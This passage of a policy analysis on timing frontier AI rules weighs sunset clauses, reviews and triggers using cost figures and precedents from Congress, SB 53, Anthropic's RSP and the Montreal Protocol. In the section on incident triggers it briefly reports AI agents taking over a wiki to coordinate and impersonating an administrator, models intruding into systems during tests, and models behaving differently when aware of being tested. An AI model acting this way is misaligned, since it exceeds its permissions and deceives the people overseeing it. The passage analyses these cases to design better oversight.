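Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to act before the probabilities are clear. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing a border works much better before the disease has spread. They argue that when a risk grows exponentially, the costs of delay often multiply while the costs of early action often only add, so delay can cost orders of magnitude more. They limit the argument to risks that could spread quickly, for example through AI systems closely connected to infrastructure, and leave its application in specific settings to future work.

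In the example, suppose the hazard from dangerous models starts at 1 percent and doubles every year. With p at 10 percent, a rule would prevent $5 billion of expected harm in the first year, then $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion. Running costs would stay at $1 billion a year, so delay would quickly become very expensive. But if the hazard started at 0.01 percent, the rule would prevent only $50 million of expected harm in the first year, and the yearly benefit would not exceed the running cost until the sixth. The agency could safely wait for a while, but if the rule took the average 37 months, work would have to start by about the end of the second year. The multiplying costs of delay therefore justify immediate action only if the agency also has some idea of the hazard's starting level, which brings back the dispute over probabilities.

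The pandemic comparison also works best once harm has begun, for example when a model is copying itself from server to server. Before then, the argument requires the hazard itself to multiply, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The costs of early action can multiply too. If a rule slowed the growth of a $100 billion industry from 20 to 19 percent a year, the lost output would be $1 billion in the first year and about $50 billion in the tenth. Requirements to test models and report incidents would probably slow growth very little. Kolt and colleagues' argument therefore supports the example rule better than it supports limits on how fast companies may develop AI.

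## Rules that expire or must be reviewed

A repealable rule did well in these comparisons largely because most assumed the agency would withdraw the rule once it proved unnecessary. In practice, officials have other work, and a rule that nobody looks at again stays in force. An agency can plan for this by writing in a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Or it can commit in the rule to a retrospective review, a study of what the rule has achieved and cost, by a set date.

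If nobody acts, duties under a sunset clause end even if the public still needs them, while duties under a review requirement continue even if they are useless.

### Scores in the example

Suppose the example rule has a sunset clause that ends it after the one-year delay, by which time the agency knows for certain whether models are dangerous. If they are not, the rule lapses without anyone having to repeal it, and developers save the later running cost of $10 billion. The sunset rule therefore starts with the same score as a repealable rule that the agency is sure to withdraw, which is 21 (in billions of dollars). If models are dangerous, someone has to renew the rule. Let s be the chance that nobody does. A wrongful lapse loses $200 billion of protection and saves $10 billion in running costs, and models have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous:

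sunset rule = 21 − 10% × (200 − 10) × s = 21 − 19s

Deferral scores 18.8 with full learning, so the sunset rule loses its advantage once s reaches about 12 percent.

That threshold is somewhat biased against the sunset rule, because an agency that defers may also fail to adopt a rule it needs. If the chance of that failure is also s, deferral scores 18.8 − 18.8s and the sunset rule still scores higher, whatever s is. Renewing a rule may well be easier than adopting one after deferral, since the agency already has staff running the rule and developers have already paid the upfront cost.

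Officials may also renew an unnecessary rule. In the 90 percent of cases where models are harmless, renewal would cost developers the later $10 billion, so a 24 percent chance of this mistake would also eliminate the sunset rule's advantage.

A review requirement adds value by raising r, the chance that the agency repeals a rule it knows to be unnecessary. With full learning, a repealable rule is worth 12 + 9r billion dollars, so each ten-percentage-point increase in r adds $0.9 billion.

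| Option, with full learning | Score |
|---|---|
| Sunset rule, needed rule never lapses | 21 |
| Sunset rule, 5% chance that a needed rule lapses | 20.05 |
| Sunset rule, 20% chance that a needed rule lapses | 17.2 |
| Reviewed rule, 80% chance of repeal if unneeded | 19.2 |
| Reviewed rule, 50% chance of repeal if unneeded | 16.5 |
| Deferral | 18.8 |

If an unneeded rule has a 20 percent chance of surviving its review, the sunset rule is better only when s is below 9.5 percent. That limit falls to 4.2 percent if the chance of danger is 20 percent instead of 10, because the expected harm from a wrongful lapse is higher and the rule is less likely to be unneeded. The more likely an agency thinks the danger is, the more it should lean towards review.

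### Sunset clauses in practice

No study appears to have measured how often needed federal safety rules lapse, so an agency has to estimate s from scattered cases.

Expiry dates in the Patriot Act made Congress reconsider the provisions they covered, but most of them only once. The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites the Act as a law that outlived its expiry date, but only 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, along with a third from a later law. In June 2015 all three lapsed for a day before Congress restored them, and it used the occasion to end the government's bulk collection of phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on terms.

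Congress has also repeatedly renewed the terrorism risk insurance programme, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack. It created the programme in 2002 for three years and extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, most recently through 2027. Some of the renewals moved more of the risk onto insurers. But the programme paid no claims in its first two decades, so Congress had little evidence of how well it would work in a disaster. An AI rule that prevented catastrophes would also leave reviewers with little evidence of how well it worked.

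Chemical security is a closer parallel to frontier AI, and a more worrying one, because it suggests that a needed rule can lapse even when almost every legislator supports it. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical sites, eventually about 3,200 of them, to protect themselves against terrorists. The department's authority expired in July 2023, ending those requirements. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

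The states have tried sunset laws on a larger scale, mostly for agencies and licensing boards rather than individual rules. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990, about a third had repealed or suspended their laws, and legislators complained about the time and money reviews took.

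In Texas, one of the states that kept its sunset law, the legislature usually decides every 12 years whether to renew an agency. In 2017 it adjourned without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because political leaders were using the bill as leverage in unrelated disputes. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. Two years later the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor used emergency powers to keep it running. Both boards survived, but if a frontier AI rule lapsed for a few months, harm might occur before anyone restored it.

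### Expiry dates for thousands of rules at once

In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried to put expiry dates on most of its rules. According to Daily Intake's *SUNSET Rule Withdrawn* (2022), the department would have had to review most rules within five years and every ten years after that, or they would have expired automatically. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *HHS Draws Curtain on the Healthcare Regulatory SUNSET Final Rule* (2022), counts more than 17,000 affected regulations and notes that HHS had never reviewed rules at anything close to the required pace.

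According to AAFP, an association of family doctors that opposed the rule, HHS expected the reviews to take 78,000 hours of work, with no dedicated funding. About 2,500 regulations would have come up for review in the first two years. If the 78,000 hours covered only those, staff would have had 31 hours, less than a working week, to find out what each one had achieved and cost. If the figure covered all 17,000 regulations, staff would have had under five hours for each.

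The rule never took effect. HHS's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022) records that opponents sued on 9 March 2021, 13 days before the start date. HHS postponed the rule, then withdrew it in May 2022 under the new administration. HHS admitted that the original analysis had significantly understated the resources needed.

President Trump returned to the idea in an April 2025 order on energy rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America’s Energy Regulations* (2025) explains that ten agencies and subagencies were to give existing energy regulations a one-year expiry date, and that any they did not extend would end by 30 September 2026. The White House wanted regulations to expire if agencies did nothing. "If bureaucrats move slowly, the default is deregulation and free markets," it wrote, as quoted by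 S&P Global.

But agencies first had to write rules inserting the expiry dates, and they could delay that step too. The deadline was 30 September 2025, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) named 53 regulations on 1 October, one day late (RTO Insider, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, 2025).

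The Energy Department issued its rule in May 2026, eight months late. The rule would have let the department extend a regulation any number of times, each time to a date no more than five years away, according to the department's abstract for *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department then withdrew the rule after critics objected, leaving a slower proposal with the same aim. The order has so far produced little public evidence of how many useful regulations lapse under such a system. Its rollout suggests that adding expiry dates to old rules takes about as much work as other rulemaking, whereas writing a date into a new rule adds almost no work.

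### Reviews in practice

Studies that compare forecasts with results show that agencies can learn from reviews. In 2005 OMB made this comparison for 47 federal rules. The predicted ratio of benefits to costs was roughly right for 11 of them, too high for 22 and too low for 14. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson of Resources for the Future examined the costs of 28 rules. Total costs were below the forecast for 14, sometimes because the rule had achieved less than the agency expected, and above it for only three. Neither sample was random, since researchers could include only rules that someone had studied after they took effect.

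These studies mostly covered harms that happen often enough to count, such as pollution and workplace injuries. A review of a frontier AI rule could check the cost forecast just as well but would struggle to check the benefits. Officials would then know exactly what developers had spent but could only guess at what the public had gained, so they might repeal a rule worth keeping. An agency can reduce this risk by saying in advance that it will not treat a year without a catastrophe as evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

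Agencies also tend to neglect reviews. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required them to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years. HHS justified its 2021 sunset rule partly by saying that it had not kept up with these reviews. GAO found in 2007 that nine other agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews in about six years. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. Wagner and colleagues similarly found that formal reviews prompted very few revisions.

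A review that leaves a rule unchanged has not necessarily failed, because the rule may have been working. But an analyst should be careful when estimating how much a review requirement adds to r. Raising r by five percentage points would add $450 million to the example rule's score. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent would put the rule ahead of deferral, but nothing in this record suggests that a review requirement alone would raise r that much.

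### Designing a rule to learn from

Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, argues in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) that agencies should plan the review while they are writing the rule. She was disappointed that OMB's 2023 draft of Circular A-4 said only that agencies "may consider" options with plans for data collection and review. She wants agencies to work out which assumptions affect the result most, design the rule to test them, and look for natural experiments, in which people already face different rules and researchers can compare the results.

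Dudley draws on advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. The Conference encourages agencies, when writing a rule, to set up a framework for reassessing it later, and to consider publishing parts of that framework in the preamble, the explanation printed with the rule. Dudley also objects to analyses that give benefits and costs for a single future year. With a forecast for each year, a reviewer could compare predictions with results soon after the rule took effect.

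An agency that follows this advice for frontier AI must first choose the length of the term. If it needs a year of data and then 29 months to write a renewal rule, the shortest sensible term is about three and a half years. Suppose the period after the delay in the example lasts ten years, so that the later running cost is $1 billion a year. With this longer term, developers of harmless models pay for 29 months more than necessary, which lowers the sunset rule's score by 2.2 and removes its advantage over deferral. But slow rulemaking would lower deferral's score even more, by 4.6, because a needed rule would be missing for 29 months. In either case, the agency can save time by drafting while it gathers evidence.

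Short terms also create more chances for a needed rule to lapse. If each renewal has a 3 percent chance of failing, the rule's chance of lapsing within ten years is 26 percent with annual renewals but only 6 percent with five-year renewals. An agency could set a fairly short first term, when it has the most to learn, and longer terms later.

Next, either the agency or Congress has to decide whether to renew the rule. An agency can act alone, but it may be reluctant to admit that its own rule has failed. Congress is more independent but much more likely to miss the deadline. If the House, the Senate and the President would each independently approve the renewal of a needed rule 95 percent of the time, the renewal would still fail 14 percent of the time, which is above the 12 percent threshold. An agency that keeps the decision should ask OIRA at the outset whether a renewal would count as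 a new rule under the ten-for-one order, since finding ten rules to repeal could delay the renewal past the deadline.

The agency must also decide what developers have to report from the first day. The sponsors of SB 53, for example, narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. The intrusions into real systems by Anthropic's models during security tests injured nobody, so most of them would probably not have counted either. A reviewer who relied on these reports would not learn about most near misses.

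The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would provide more information. It would require developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An agency should also ask developers to report incidents from the year before the rule began. Otherwise, a rise in reports could mean either that incidents had become more common or only that companies had started reporting them.

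Even with good data, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. A year without a catastrophe is likely with or without the rule, so the reviewer has to look at more frequent events, for example by measuring how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards or how long a developer takes to notice an intrusion.

The agency could apply the rule to some randomly chosen developers a year before the others and compare the two groups. With six large developers, three in each group, this would be a weak test. Even if the rule had no effect, the three best performers would all be in the early group one time in 20 by chance. The delay would also lower the rule's score by about 2 if half of the first year's hazard came from the companies that started late. To make up for that, the experiment would have to raise the agency's chance of learning the truth by about 22 percentage points, even if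 repeal were certain.

A cheaper experiment would cover every developer but vary the method. The Administrative Conference suggests allowing alternative approaches so that a later review can find which works best. For example, half of the new models could go to one kind of auditor and half to another, and testers could then try to break the safeguards of both groups. This would compare many models instead of six companies, although models from the same company share safeguards, so their results would not be fully independent. The results would also be more useful for improving the rule than for deciding whether to keep it.

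Dudley would also let states take the lead where this could produce natural experiments, but only on problems that don't raise interstate commerce issues. Frontier AI does raise them, since a model released in one state is available in every state. Reports under SB 53 may still help a federal agency, but no state can show what the country would be like without its rule.

Finally, the agency has to fund the review. A $10 million review of the example rule would pay for itself if it raised the chance of repealing an unneeded rule by about a tenth of a percentage point. But the agency pays for the review while developers get most of the savings, so it may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Congress could set aside funds in advance or charge developers a fee. If developers hired the reviewers, the reviewers would have a reason to please them. A similar problem could arise under the FRONTIER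 Act, which would have the largest developers hire licensed outside bodies to assess their safety measures. As a partial safeguard, GAO would report every year on whether those bodies were independent of the industry.

### Sunset clauses in two AI bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, combines a sunset clause with regular reviews. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, and it would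 update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The yearly updates are a strength, because seven years is a long time in this field. If METR's estimate of a 129-day doubling time held, the length of tasks that models can complete would double about 20 times before the programme ended. The plan would also have to suggest how oversight could keep up with the technology. But the department would not have to estimate what the programme cost developers or how much it had reduced the danger, and Congress would need both figures to decide on renewal. The bill covers every developer above the threshold at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. It also provides no money.

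The expiry date is harder to justify. The programme mainly produces information, and ending it would save relatively little and leave Congress knowing less about models that would probably be far more capable than today's. A sunset clause makes more sense for expensive duties, such as obtaining approval before release, than for the tests and reports that would show whether those duties were still necessary.

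The sunset clause ends the programme, but it does not clearly end the ban on releasing a model without taking part in it. Read literally, the bill would forbid new releases once there was no programme to join. A court would probably reject that reading, but a sunset clause should list every duty that ends with it.

The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill appears not to have moved since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

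The FRONTIER Act puts expiry dates on individual orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. These short terms are reasonable because an unnecessary order could stop a company's main business and cost a great deal every week. But keeping a model suspended for a year would take four renewals, and if each had a 5 percent chance of failing when the danger was still real, a needed suspension would have a 19 percent chance of ending too soon.

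The bill has no such limit on its override of state laws. The June draft would have ended the override after three years, as Roll Call reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticizes the lack of a sunset in the July version in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. ARI also expects the federal system of outside assessors to take years to set up, while the override would apply at once. If ARI is right, a later start date for the override would do more to close that gap than an expiry date, but an expiry date would make Congress check whether the federal system had ever begun to work.

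### The yearly update under SB 53

California's SB 53 has no end date, but section 22757.14 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

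The law currently defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When the department reviews these thresholds, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favour a simple measure such as computing power, even if a test of dangerous abilities would track the risk better.

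The review is narrow, because the department does not have to ask whether the law has made anyone safer, what it has cost, or whether the state still needs it. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has examined, which will provide some of the evidence for a fuller review. The summary will have the same gaps as the reports the office receives.

The department can also only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but to answer the bill's opponents, legislators replaced that power with the yearly report. If the legislature ignores the report, the old definitions stay in force, no matter how much the technology has changed.

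## Triggers that start, tighten or lift a rule

A trigger changes a rule when a measurable event happens or a number passes a threshold the agency fixed in advance, whereas a sunset clause changes it on a set date. The agency writes the rule, takes comments and publishes the final text now, but developers have no duties, or only light ones such as reporting, until the trigger is met.

Suppose an agency starts work on 1 January 2027 and strong evidence of danger appears on 1 January 2031. The table compares a rule that includes a trigger to one that the agency starts writing only when it sees that evidence. It uses the average times from the earlier timeline and an invented figure of one month for checking that the trigger has fired.

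| Stage | Rule written after the evidence | Rule with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | 29 months | None (finished in June 2029) |
| Wait before taking effect | 2 months | None (finished in August 2029) |
| Checking that the trigger has fired | None | 1 month |
| Time to comply | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total after the evidence | 37 months | 7 months |
| Full protection begins | February 2034 | August 2031 |

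With a trigger, the rule goes through drafting, public comment and OIRA's review before the evidence arrives instead of after. These steps still take as long, so this trigger could not fire before August 2029 and would not help against a danger that appeared sooner. The six months for compliance would also still delay protection, unless developers prepare in advance or the agency sets the threshold low enough for the trigger to fire well before the danger arrives.

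### What a trigger is worth

In the example, suppose that the agency finishes the rule at the start of the one-year delay and that the trigger can fire only at the end. Let d be the chance that it fires if models are dangerous, and a the chance that it fires if they are not. Firing correctly prevents 200 of harm for a cost of 12, and a false alarm costs developers 12 for nothing (in billions of dollars):

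10% × d × (200 − 12) − 90% × a × 12 = 18.8d − 10.8a

If d is 80 percent and a is 10 percent, the trigger scores 14, compared with 12 for the permanent rule. With a at 10 percent, the trigger beats the permanent rule when d is above 70 percent.

With equally good evidence, deferral would score the same as the trigger if the agency could adopt a rule instantly. If the agency needed 29 months, and the period after the delay lasted ten years, deferral would score only 10.5, so the time the trigger saves is worth about $3.5 billion. A trigger that fired earlier would score higher, because the rule would prevent some of the harm during the delay. If it fired halfway through the year, it would score 15.9.

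If officials could ignore the trigger and did so one time in five, the score would fall to 11.2, below the permanent rule's score. The accident exception in the spaceflight ban let officials ignore its trigger.

A rule can also become outdated while it waits for its trigger. If it had lost half its effect by the time the trigger was met, it would score 6.0, and an agency that expected this would do better to write the rule later, even if rulemaking then took the usual time. Triggers therefore suit duties that stay useful as models change, such as protecting model weights from theft.

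The agency must also choose how sensitive to make the trigger. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but causes more false alarms. In the example, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate raises the detection rate by at least 0.57 points. If the chance of danger is 20 percent instead of 10, 0.26 points is enough.

A trigger can also lift duties. Suppose the full rule applies from the start and ends automatically if the same evidence is reassuring. The first year then has a net benefit of 2 and the later period 14.3, for a total of 16.3. This is more than the 14.0 from a trigger that starts the rule, because the public is protected during the delay. If the sunk cost were above about 4.8 instead of 2, starting the rule by trigger would be better. However, a lifting trigger relies on reassuring results, which are the least reliable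 kind when models are aware of being tested, so the agency should require more than a clean test before duties end.

### Choosing what to measure

| Trigger | When the warning comes | How a developer might avoid it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs | Developers and the companies that rent them chips |
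| Test results | Usually before release | Test weakly, or choose easy tests | Developers and any outside testers they admit |
| Incidents | After a near miss or actual harm | Look less hard, or report late | Developers, and sometimes victims |
| Research acceleration | Possibly before a dangerous model exists | Choose a favourable baseline or measure | Developers |
| Expert panel's finding | Whenever the panel has seen enough | Withhold records or lobby the panel | Developers, unless the panel can demand records |

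Training compute gives the earliest warning and is the easiest to check, because a developer has to plan for it and large purchases of chips are hard to hide. But it is only loosely related to danger. If every new frontier model exceeds the threshold, the trigger fires whether or not models are dangerous, so d and a are both 100 percent and the trigger scores 8, the same as a deferral in which the agency learns nothing. A compute threshold is better suited to starting cheap duties, such as testing, than to starting the whole rule.

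Test results are closer to what the agency cares about, but a test can stop working before the trigger is due to fire. In November 2026, METR staff reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A trigger tied to a test can't distinguish between new models once they all pass it.

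Incidents are harder to dismiss as artificial, but they may be disclosed late. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also impersonated an administrator by swapping one letter of the username for a Cyrillic lookalike. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. An incident trigger therefore needs a reporting deadline and penalties for missing it. It should also count near misses.

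An expert panel can weigh evidence that no formula covers, and a developer cannot satisfy it just by improving one score. But a panel is slower. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic involved about 15 interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A panel would also need legal power to see company records.

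Developers can influence almost any trigger because they hold most of the data. The agency can reduce this influence by making the duties start automatically for any developer that misses a deadline for submitting test results. If reporting duties raised d from 60 to 80 percent, they would add about $3.8 billion to the score, far more than the reports should cost.

Using two triggers can also help. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of detecting real danger and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Either one alone scores 10.7. If they are independent, the score rises to 14.7 when either can start the rule, but falls to 6.7 when both must fire. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a developer that hid bad test results might hide incidents too.

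### If-then commitments

AI companies have used triggers in their own safety policies since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who later joined Anthropic, calls them "if-then commitments" in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, users should not be able to get that help from it easily.

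A trigger lets a developer prepare for a danger without slowing down before the danger exists. People who disagree about when a model will gain an ability may still agree on what to do when it does. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve this kind of preparation, including finding software flaws dramatically faster and automating AI research.

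This reasoning resembles the case for a trigger in a federal rule, except that a company can usually rewrite its own commitment when the condition is close to being met.

### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of its changes since 2023. Several of these changes removed a trigger or weakened the consequences of meeting it.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
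|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first considered, the ability does not call for them |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
| February 2026 | The company separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry | If one developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace |
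| July 2026 | AI-driven acceleration does not meet the research threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that security standard. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell short. It now promises to delay only in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong protections, though it says it may pause in other cases. Karnofsky defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments, including when other developers did not make similar ones.

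These changes do not prove bad faith. Anthropic also added thresholds, including the one on AI research, and some of its reasons are good. In 2024, for instance, it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required itself to show that a model was far from a threshold. An agency might want to copy this approach, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold to fix a problem or because the change was convenient, especially when the change comes just before the threshold would matter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the definitions have grown from simple statements into more detailed ones, and more detail can leave more to argue about.

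Anthropic's reason for the February 2026 change supports a federal trigger. A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals, but a federal rule would bind every developer in the country.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

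Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic relied on, is a doubling in the pace of progress that the company observes or expects. At double the pace, models make two years of baseline progress in one year, so if they would normally improve ninefold in a year, by the company's combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would instead improve 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

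The prospectus also shows why Anthropic might not want to wait for observations. In October the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Benchmark scores describe models that researchers have finished building, so a trigger based on them would take effect after much of the research it was meant to govern had been done.

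Acceleration is also hard to measure precisely. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark analysis put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A trigger set at twice the earlier rate could therefore fire under one reasonable analysis and not under another.

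The dispute over Anthropic's August report was about whether the company had crossed the threshold of acceleration by a factor of 2. The public version put the acceleration below that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that it had, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

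Small errors matter when the figure is this close to the threshold. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had wrongly counted one missing survey answer as a negative response. METR also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which show changes earlier.

A trigger based on expectation can fire sooner, which raises its value in the example, but it depends on forecasts that outsiders may be unable to check. Anthropic's filing names no future model and gives no figure or date for the expected acceleration, and the company kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. An agency could use forecasts if developers had to submit them confidentially, along with their assumptions, and the agency later compared the forecasts with results. It could also let either a forecast or a measurement fire the trigger, so a developer could not delay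 the rule by forecasting slow progress.

Meeting the threshold did not force Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for better security research, records of all critical development work and deeper checks of its models' behaviour, but the company does not commit to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps on 30 November. The company is delaying the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. It is unclear how far the threshold prompted these steps.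 Amodei chose them after the threshold was met, whereas a federal trigger would have them ready in advance and apply them to every developer.

### Two public precedents

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the longest record of adjusting limits as evidence improves. Panels of scientists and other experts assess the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then tighten the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. These adjustments bind every member without further ratification. Under the article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, they take effect six months after members receive formal notice, unless the decision sets another date.

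Countries have used this power often. The original treaty would have halved production of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. The 1990 meeting changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 meeting moved the date for richer countries to 1996. The 1992 change took about ten months to come into force, according to the dates in the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995 and 1997. Some changes were small. In 1995, for example, countries lowered one figure, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent, in the formula that caps a group of substitute chemicals (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

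Countries still have to agree on each change, so this is not an automatic trigger. It works quickly because they settled the procedure in advance and limited it to schedules. Adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI rule could similarly make it easy to change a number and harder to add a new kind of duty.

The AI problem is harder than the ozone problem for two reasons. Scientists need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, but they can measure the ozone layer without asking a chemical company. The ozone layer also changes slowly enough for an assessment every four years. At METR's estimated pace, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double about 11 times in that period.

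The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, a threshold that can be adjusted. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, and then has extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after an alert from a scientific panel, so using less compute does not guarantee that a developer avoids these duties.

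The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves, without a new law. California's technology department has no such power under SB 53. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power does not yet have a record like the Montreal Protocol's, and the threshold was still the original 10<sup>25</sup> when the duties began to apply in August 2025.

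### Legal limits on a US rule that changes itself

A US agency has less freedom to change its rules unless Congress grants it more. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, an agency generally needs notice and comment to amend a binding rule as well as to issue one. A trigger avoids a second round because the public has already had a chance to comment on it. The proposal should therefore state what the agency will measure and how, which duties will follow, and who will decide that the trigger has been met. A court may reject a final rule that commenters could not have anticipated from the proposal.

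Once an agency has adopted a formula by rule, it can apply the formula but can't replace it without asking for public comment. In *City of Idaho Falls v. FERC* (2011), a federal appeals court set aside fees that FERC charged hydropower operators for using federal land. FERC had based its fees on a Forest Service fee schedule, and when the Forest Service changed its method, FERC adopted the new figures without asking for comment. An AI agency could probably raise a compute threshold each year by a published formula. Its legal position would be much weaker if, without asking for comment, it switched to a different test of dangerous abilities because every model had passed the old one.

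The agency cannot require "the latest version" of an outside test, because the Office of the Federal Register approves only a specific edition of a document incorporated into a rule, and the rule does not cover later revisions. The agency could instead define the model ability of concern, such as guiding untrained people through making a pathogen, and leave the choice of test to later guidance. This would keep the rule current for longer, but a vague definition gives developers less warning of what they must do. Developers could also argue that the guidance was really a new rule.

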